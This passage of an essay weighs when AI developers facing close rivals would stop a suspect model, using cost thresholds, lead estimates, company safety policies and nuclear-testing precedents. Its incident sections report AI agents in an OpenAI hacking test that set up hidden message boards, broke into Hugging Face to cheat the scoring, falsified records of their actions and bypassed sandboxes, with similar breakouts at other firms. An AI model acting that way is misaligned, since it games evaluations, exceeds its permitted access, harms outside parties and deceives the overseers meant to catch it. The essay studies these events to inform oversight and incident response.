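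In the earlier example, a single alarm raised the probability of dangerous misalignment from 0.5% to 7.4%. By this rule, a state that knows its rival will stop should stop too only if a disaster would be at least 12.5 times as bad as winning would be good. Before the alarm, that threshold was 199 times. A second, independent alarm would raise the probability to 56% and lower the threshold to 0.8 times, so almost anyone should then prefer a joint stop.

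The result again depends on what a pause means, because a pause that eventually leads to safe development is much easier to justify on selfish grounds than a permanent ban. At a risk of 15%, the post's rule requires a disaster 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, while evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model need one only 1.59 times as bad. The post assumes that if both sides stop, nobody builds anything and neither gains, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model both sides go on towards a safe superintelligence and each has an even chance of getting there first.

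Someone who shares MIRI's view already had enough reason to want a joint stop, and someone who values a safe win almost as highly as survival will want far more evidence than a single warning sign. Such a sign may therefore matter most to people whose views fall between these two.

### When the two sides see different risks

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *K* and leave differing beliefs for later work. The assumption matters a great deal, because one optimistic state is enough to start a race that the other didn't want. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and one thinks *K* is 4 while the other thinks it is 1. The less worried state races regardless. The more worried state would pause if the other did, but it knows the other will race, so it races too.

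A warning sign can easily produce such a split. The developer's testers have seen the logs, but the competitor has only the developer's account and may suspect that the developer is exaggerating to slow it down. The two might disagree even if they saw the same evidence. Barnett and Scher point out that evidence of AI risk that convinces some people often fails to convince others.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit. All three show concern, but none measures how a government would weigh a loss of control against a lead over its rival. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest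 the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

The United States and China may not be competing for the same thing. A reader of the KU Leuven essay objected that China mostly wants cheap AI models and industrial robots, and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. If so, the United States would lose less strategically by pausing work on superintelligence than these models imply. But to act on this, it would have to be convinced that the reader is right about China.

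## How much ground a stop loses

The competitor's four-month lag in the running example is arbitrary, and real leads are harder to establish. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. David Sacks's figure of six to nine months falls in the same range. If they are right, a three-month halt could erase an American company's whole lead over another American company, but only a quarter to a half of its lead over China.

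### Measuring a lead

Independent estimates often compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was 9% in May and averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper and may have used a different measure.

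How many months a gap in test scores represents depends on how fast scores are rising. If the best score rises by two points a month, a six-point gap equals three months, but at six points a month it equals only one. Scores also bunch together once a test becomes too easy, which may explain part of a shrinking gap. The lead also depends on the task. ChinaTechNews reports that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI reached the top of the world ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes software largely on its own, so the United States had no lead on that measure.

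A more direct method is to count the months between the leader reaching a score and the rival matching it. This is close to the definition of a lead, but it describes the past and usually covers only released models.

The past gap between American and Chinese models may be a poor guide to how much ground a stop would lose. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They say Chinese companies get part of their capability from American progress, through smuggled chips, theft and distillation. Withdrawing a single suspect model from the public could therefore slow those companies a little, since they could no longer train on its outputs.

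Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, thinks having more computing power matters more than being a few months ahead in research, so months are the wrong unit for the ground a stop loses. On Parrack's figures, the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many AI researchers a country can run, as well as how many experiments, so a country with far more of it could recover lost time quickly.

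Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If four American companies shared the country's computing power equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a pooled Chinese project. The national advantage also doesn't help an American company whose nearest competitor is another American company with as many chips.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

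Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text. According to StanislavKrym's quotation, no incident prompted the decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

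Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland estimates its effect on dangerous capabilities at two to three days, about a fifteenth of the nominal delay. His figure is the median from the AI Futures Project's model, and he thinks it is slightly too low.

The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continued, as it would in the narrow version of Irving's pause. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call the unused progress that builds up during a delay an *overhang*. They consider it a weakness of limits on pretraining, because a company could catch up very quickly once the limit ended. The same effect means that a company loses less of its lead by delaying. They also think it plausible that later stages of training could take existing pretrained models as far as fully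 automated AI research.

Both descriptions of the delay could be accurate. A product that reaches customers six weeks late may lose sales to a competitor even if the company's research has barely slowed. But the two figures lead to different decisions. If the developer in the running example loses six weeks of lead by stopping, the strategic cost is about 6.9 units and the evidence threshold is 8.3%. A single alarm raises *p* to 7.4%, which isn't quite enough to justify a stop. If the developer loses three days, the threshold is 2.5% and one alarm is more than enough.

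Outsiders can't be sure that the delay set Anthropic back even three days. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow it more than the delay. That reader added that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much in the autumn because of safety problems. If so, Anthropic may have lost little ground to OpenAI.

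Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers worries about China by saying that America has other ways to slow it down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

### Waiting before a new model does research

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its CEO, Amodei, wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

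Lifland gives estimates for two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can fully automate AI research, and a *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

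A waiting period for each new model can delay progress by more than its own length, because each model starts helping with research later and so its successor also arrives later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. They got 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. They explain that research continues during the wait because researchers can use the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

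These estimates assume strict rules. The 14-day figures assume the company keeps waiting throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. The 60- to 90-day figures assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A rule that covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, would probably lose the company less ground.

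Reducing the research itself loses far more ground. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid AI-driven progress) by a year.

All of these forecasts are very uncertain. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and the model behind them had recently been badly wrong. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. That November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already doing so, and they couldn't confidently explain the model's error.

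Small changes to the model can also shift the forecast. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves slowly at the kinds of research judgement that people find hard to check. Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029 under that assumption, compared with June 2027 under one like the AI Futures Project's. This 20-month difference is several times longer than any delay in the table.

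### Withdrawing one suspect model

Anthropic delayed a model that didn't exist yet, whereas a developer that withdraws a suspect model takes away a tool its staff may use every day and leaves them with an older one.

Shutting down a suspect model resembles a waiting period before deployment, which elifland and romeo (2026) call a deployment lag in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. A developer that goes back to a three-month-old model is in effect working under a three-month lag. But a lag ends on a known date, after which the newer model comes into use unchanged, whereas a shutdown lasts until engineers have found and fixed the fault, and the repaired model may be less capable.

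Suppose the shutdown lasts *T* months and the fallback model lets the developer work at a fraction *s* of its usual pace. The developer then loses *T*(1 − *s*) months of progress. If the competitor keeps its own pace, a three-month shutdown in the running example has these costs:

| Pace with the fallback model | Lead lost | Strategic cost | Evidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 months | 1.5 units | 3.4% |
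| 80% | 0.6 months | 3 units | 4.9% |
| 50% | 1.5 months | 7.5 units | 8.8% |
| No work possible | 3 months | 15 units | 14.8% |

A single alarm justifies the shutdown if the fallback preserves 80% of the pace, but not if it preserves only half. A developer that keeps a good older model ready can therefore act on weaker evidence.

How much speed a real company would lose depends on how much of its research the suspect model was doing. The best public evidence comes from staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. They found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold speed-up from these figures.

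If Anthropic gave up all AI assistance and returned to its old pace, it would work at 1/1.7, or 59%, of its present pace. Over three months, it would lose about 1.2 months of progress. The loss would probably be larger, because faster research has already used up many of the easier ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that each further gain takes more work, so AI may now have to make researchers about ten times as productive just to keep overall progress at double speed. People working without AI might not manage even the old pace. But a developer that withdraws one model rarely gives up all AI assistance, so it should lose much less if it can fall back on a recent model.

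The doubling is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Retraining may have to be repeated. If each attempt takes three months and has an even chance of removing the fault, the shutdown lasts six months on average. With an 80% fallback, this doubles the expected strategic cost to 6 units and raises the threshold from 4.9% to 7.5%, just above what a single alarm provides. A fault from pretraining is likely to take longer to fix than one from a later, shorter stage.

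If the fault returns after retraining, the developer has reason to suspect its methods and might have to go back two or three generations to find a model it trusts. This lowers *s* just as *T* is growing. The makers of the hypothetical Model D, who trusted none of their earlier models, were in the bottom row of the table.

### Why lost weeks could become dearer

A model that speeds up research also helps to build its successor. Cotra expects automation to help researchers more as models improve. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

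If progress is twice as fast, a week's delay still leaves a developer a week behind where it would have been, but that week contains twice as much progress, so the developer falls further behind in capability. If the value of a lead depends on the capability gap, a month of lead in the running example would then be worth 10 units instead of 5. A three-month shutdown with a 50% fallback would lose 15 units instead of 7.5, and its threshold would rise from 8.8% to 14.8%, unless the possible disaster had also grown.

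When AI progress is accelerating, a developer has a reason to investigate warning signs early, while a shutdown would still lose fairly little ground. The fallback model also becomes more important, because a three-month-old model may be nearly as good as the newest one when progress is slow but far behind it when progress is fast.

An overhang, or backlog of unused discoveries, could reduce the ground lost. Staff who keep working with an older model still make discoveries, and the developer can use the whole backlog at once when it resumes. However, Larsen and colleagues warn that rivals may obtain unused discoveries through leaks or theft. A rival might then use them before the developer does.

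### The missile gap

A developer decides whether to stop based on what it believes about its rival, and governments have badly misjudged their rivals before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimates warned that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap", and early in 1961 his administration sped up America's missile programmes.

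In September 1961, a US National Intelligence Estimate drawing on satellite photographs put the Soviet force at just 10 to 25 launchers, so the gap was in the United States' favor.

A developer that overestimates its competitor's progress could keep a suspect AI model running when it should shut it down. A proposal to halt American missile production in 1960 would have met a similar mistake, the belief that the country was already falling behind. Suppose a shutdown would have a strategic cost of 5 units, but the developer estimates it at 20. It will then wait for *p* to reach 18.3% when 6.7% would have been enough, and it will ignore any alarm that puts *p* between those two values.

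AI companies have good reasons to hide their progress. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Competitors must therefore judge each other's progress from released models, leaks and public statements. Companies may exaggerate their own progress to attract investment, or a foreign rival's to argue for lighter regulation. Photographs can't settle the matter as they could the number of Soviet launchers, because a picture of a data centre doesn't show how capable its models are.

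Governments also underestimate their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than most American analysts expected, and Western governments long failed to discover the size of its biological weapons programme. A developer that thinks its competitor is six months behind might accept a three-month shutdown. If the competitor is only one month behind, it will be two months ahead when the developer resumes.

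## What developers have done when warning signs appeared

If rivalry makes AI companies less responsive to warnings in practice as well as in theory, their promises and behaviour should show it. Their written promises do make allowances for competitors, but their behaviour is harder to interpret. In the summer of 2026, AI models at several companies broke into outsiders' computer systems during tests. OpenAI, which had the most serious case, did not act on several warnings, but then stopped a large amount of work.

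### What the companies promise

The leading developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level in cybersecurity and self-improvement until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to meet new laws but kept this one as the foundation.

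OpenAI's promise to halt depends on what a model can do, not on whether it is misaligned. Signs of misalignment matter indirectly, because OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would hold against a misaligned model. This rule wouldn't require the developer in the running example to halt just because its model had disabled a logging tool.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. The clause covers the level of safeguards and doesn't address withdrawing a suspect model.

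In early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive told TIME magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

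Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, gives a slightly different reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. In the earlier formula, this is a claim that *d* is positive, whereas the executive's remark is closer to a claim about the strategic cost. Anthropic adds that the situation hasn't arisen yet.

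The company still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
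- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Even with a model that powerful, the developer in the running example would fit neither case, because its competitor is only four months behind and outsiders don't know how careful it is. Anthropic would still be free to pause, as it clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026), and it says it would strongly consider doing so, but it wouldn't have promised to.

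When the companies don't know what a competitor is doing, OpenAI therefore has to leave its safeguards as they are, while Anthropic's commitments to delay don't apply. Developers seldom know much about each other's unreleased models, so in a close race Anthropic will usually rely on its own judgement at the time.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, saying that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

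### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that use software tools on their own. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible.

In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some agents also worked on falsifying records of their actions. Many recognised that the attack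 was outside their task but joined anyway, and a few refused.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, played a smaller part.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the warning signs, and it describes those chances in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

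| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test, where agents were using the message board | Nothing, because on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
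| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service, which had then failed | The service, while staff rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence that the agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face | Active runs of the test, then all new ones |
| 23–29 July | The investigation continued | All work with the research model and its close relatives |

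The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the on-call staff gave their advice. OpenAI didn't stop the test permanently until 22 days after that advice, about eight weeks after the first sighting.

The break-in did little economic damage, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers. On Stix and colleagues' scale, it was probably a deviation, the mildest degree. People who studied it worried more about what it implied. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought it might be the last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He thinks such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure within 6 to 12 months, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

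### Why nobody stopped the test sooner

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although another team had seen agents using it in late May. Its explanation doesn't mention competitors. With hindsight, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's list of remedies points to more mundane obstacles. The company is now setting out who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests this was unclear before. It is also building a tool that can halt every test of a given kind across the company, so in July its responders presumably had no quick way to do that. The AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated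 them on internal use of its best models and on its main training runs, which it thought were riskier.

The hacking test probably also made the signs harder to read, because an agent that probes a network during such a test looks much like an agent doing its job. On 27 June, the responders traced the alert to a known test and may have thought that explained it.

Rivalry is a poor explanation for the advice of 27 June, because halting one test run for a few days would hardly have slowed OpenAI's research. In the running example, such a pause would have a strategic cost of well under one unit, so the evidence threshold would be almost as low as for a developer with no rival. The staff had real evidence, but they still let the test continue.

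Competition could have had an earlier, indirect effect by leading OpenAI to build its tests faster than its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring now adds about 20% to the computing power used by the systems being monitored, and a company with no rivals might have accepted that extra computing sooner. But OpenAI has published nothing showing that competition influenced how it weighed the extra computing.

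### What OpenAI stopped afterwards

After the break-in, OpenAI paused any use of its frontier models in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It restored more limited use fairly quickly. It then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company says the work caused great cost and delays to its frontier research.

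These measures, the shutdown of one suspect model and a partial development pause, had two causes. On 7 August, OpenAI also announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

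OpenAI had promised to halt at the Critical level, but it continued Astra training and tests that met the new security requirements and put a significant number of other jobs on hold. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, and it described stronger safeguards for the release. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, although the timing may look convenient.

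The pause is still evidence against the strongest version of the claim about rivalry, that no company in a close race will stop for a warning. On 14 August, OpenAI's nearest competitor, Anthropic, said that it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its pause four days later.

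But a short pause isn't a severe test. If the developer in the running example made no progress for two weeks, it would lose about 2.5 units, and its evidence threshold would be 4.4%. Even the single noisy alarm used earlier, which raises the probability of danger to 7.4%, would justify that pause, and OpenAI had far more evidence.

Competition may even have made the pause more attractive. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause. Losing staff to more careful rivals is a strategic disadvantage of carrying on, and the formula does not include it. Freedman also expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking whether a model is aligned to affect how long the efforts lasted. Both companies were preparing to go public.

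Anthropic didn't give competition as its reason for carrying on, either. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, which amounts to claiming that the danger is low. That could be right, but a company that feared losing ground would also have a strong reason to say so.

### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's models also got into outside systems during tests. Axios points out that someone had given them internet access by accident, so they didn't escape from a sealed environment. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks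 recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

Amodei described the incidents outside OpenAI as similar but less severe, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. In September he proposed a slower pace of development, with outside evaluators to check it, and said he didn't mean a halt to training. When Anthropic later delayed a training run, it said no incident had prompted the decision.

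In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar case, which Meta confirmed. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google confirmed another case in September, in which its Gemini model entered three companies' systems.

Four companies have seen similar behaviour, which makes the cause more likely to be something they share, such as training that rewards a model for finishing a task by almost any means. If so, a company that stops alone removes only part of the danger. Amodei drew a similar conclusion and called for the companies to coordinate.

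### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI announced the rule mentioned earlier, that staff must pause a flagged activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers only the most serious alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The company aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting the activity, so about an hour could pass before anyone has to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded to an alert.

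The smaller the loss from a pause, the heavier the burden of proof that the rule can reasonably place on staff who want to carry on. Suppose the total loss from pausing one activity is 0.1 units and the loss from the possible disaster is 100. The threshold for pausing is then about 0.1%, so staff should carry on only if they are at least 99.9% sure that the alarm is false. "Conclusively" is a reasonable word for that standard. If the loss from a pause were as large as the loss from the full shutdown in the running example, the threshold would be 18.3%, as calculated earlier, and staff would need to be only about 82% sure.

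The rule makes the most difference when staff are unsure. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced the source of the suspicious activity, but they couldn't have called the alert false because the activity was real. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test if the alert had counted as severe enough. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

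Staff could still weaken the rule without breaking it, by classifying fewer alerts as severe or by becoming too quick to call an alert false after a run of harmless ones. The rule covers particular activities, such as a training run or a test, and not the use of a model as a whole. It sets a deadline for pausing but no standard of evidence for restarting. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can approve a restart. Pressure from a competitor is likely to matter more in that decision than in the decision to pause, because the developer loses more the longer the pause lasts.

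### Scenarios and exercises

*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast in the form of a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, contains the best-known fictional version of the choice. Researchers at the leading American company find circumstantial evidence that its best model is deceiving them. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must vote on whether to keep using the model.

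The story then has two endings. In one, the committee makes some quick fixes and carries on with the model, the warning signs disappear, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers, and shuts the model down in favour of an older one that is easier to understand. The evidence and the Chinese competitor are the same in both. The scenario shows how the argument about a close rival might come up in such a meeting, but it isn't a prediction of which side would win.

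*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) provides a little more evidence, drawn from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and companies developing AI. The organisers repeatedly saw races destabilise the game. However, these are their impressions of players with nothing real at stake, and the game covers AI development as a whole, not the withdrawal of one suspect model.

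In his 2024 post *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thought that a company might keep using an AI even after catching it trying to escape. He imagined a company whose AI does most of its research. He expected people who already worried about AI to be horrified, but others at the company could reply that models often do strange things, and that this one might be imitating stories about rogue AI from its training data. The model would also be extremely valuable, and competitors would be close behind.

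OpenAI's response only partly fits Shlegeris's argument. Within a week of linking its agents to the break-in, the company stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible, even though the agents seem to have been trying to improve a test score rather than escape. But only a few of its staff had used that model. Shlegeris was writing about a model that a company depends on for most of its work, where his argument is strongest.

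Much think-tank advice is about preparing for the decision. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides the problem into detecting an incident, escalating it to the right people, and containing it. At OpenAI, detection partly worked, since staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the failure was mostly in escalation.

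The warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed for the Institute for Security and Technology might have helped with that. Agents that falsify records to hide how they got an answer could count as both deceptive and self-preserving, which would be enough to reach Level 3 out of 5. A fixed count gives an on-call engineer a reason to wake somebody senior. But it is useful only if someone has all the observations, and at OpenAI different teams had seen different parts of the problem.

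### Separating rivalry from revenue, doubt and habit

OpenAI withdrew the research model, which earned nothing, and kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale. Revenue may have influenced that decision, but a company that cared only about safety might have made the same choice. The research model had done most of the damage, and Sol's customers use it with safeguards that were missing from the tests. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Revenue is also hard to separate from rivalry here, because customers who lost Sol might have gone to Anthropic.

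There is better evidence for doubt and poor communication, at least before the break-in. Habit may also have contributed. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a common problem in training, and staff who see it every week may stop treating it as a sign of anything worse, much as NASA's engineers got used to damaged seals. This is a guess, since nobody has published an account of what the on-call staff were thinking, and OpenAI's response was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

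The direct evidence that rivalry influences developers comes from their policies, above all from Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge that could have forced it to stop. The company named competitors as a reason. But the decision changed a rule, and does not show that the company ignored a particular warning.

Companies mention competitors in their policies but not in their incident reports. Competition is a respectable reason for keeping options open in a policy, but citing it in a report on a break-in would mean admitting that the company had knowingly taken a risk with other people's systems. The same pattern could therefore appear whether or not rivalry had influenced the companies' decisions. Outsiders also hear mostly about warnings that ended in an incident. A company that left a suspect model running because a rival was close would have little reason to tell anyone if nothing went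 wrong.

A better test would be to compare how one company handled similar warnings when its lead was long and when it was short, using notes written at the time. Each case would need to involve a model the company depended on and a stop of months rather than days. None of the stops in 2026 was that disruptive for the company that made it.

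## How rivals respond to a stop and what would make one cheaper

The stops of 2026 were probably too short to make any competitor change its plans. If a developer switched off a model it depended on and kept it off for several months, its rivals would have to decide what the stop meant. Their interpretation would affect how much the developer lost by stopping, because a rival that also stopped would gain no ground. It would also determine *d*, the change in the risk of a disaster at the rival.

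### What a rival might make of a stop

A competitor could see a stop as weakness and speed up. It could suspect a trick, such as the developer passing off an ordinary engineering delay as caution. It could take the stop as an invitation to stop too. Or it could take it as a sign that this kind of model is dangerous, and check its own model for the same fault.

A competitor can infer less from a stop if developers often stop for other reasons. Suppose the competitor in the running example sees a 5% chance that both companies' models share a dangerous fault. It expects a developer to announce a safety stop 60% of the time after finding such a fault, and 20% of the time without finding one. News of a stop raises the competitor's estimate from 5% to 13.6%. If the developer also publishes logs that would rarely exist without a real fault, so that the 20% falls to 2%, the estimate rises to 61%.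 With a threshold of 18.3%, the competitor would act if it saw the logs but not on the announcement alone.

A developer that shuts down one suspect model doesn't need to ask others to do anything, so a rival has little reason to suspect a trick. A development pause usually comes with a request that others join, and a rival that is behind may then think the leader wants to keep its lead.

### Two nuclear precedents

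On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to follow. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one, so Western governments suspected a trick and carried on testing. But in August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a ban were due to start in Geneva. The Soviets resumed testing that autumn and fired their last two devices in early November. All three countries then stopped for nearly three years.

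This moratorium was not backed by a treaty. Negotiators couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It set off more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb in history. It had almost certainly prepared for these tests while the moratorium still held. The United States responded with an underground test within weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until the following April.

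An AI company that pauses runs the same risk if its rival uses the pause to prepare a rapid advance. But some restraint returned after the nuclear test moratorium collapsed. In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning them. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

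The nuclear cuts of 1991 went better. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty or sending inspectors, though American officials later complained that Russia hadn't done everything it promised.

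A failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments worry about who controlled the Soviet weapons. Many of the weapons they withdrew had little military use by then and were dangerous to keep. A suspect AI model could be similar if its owner sees it as a hazard. A model that does much of a company's research is more like the bombs of 1961, which each side still badly wanted to improve.

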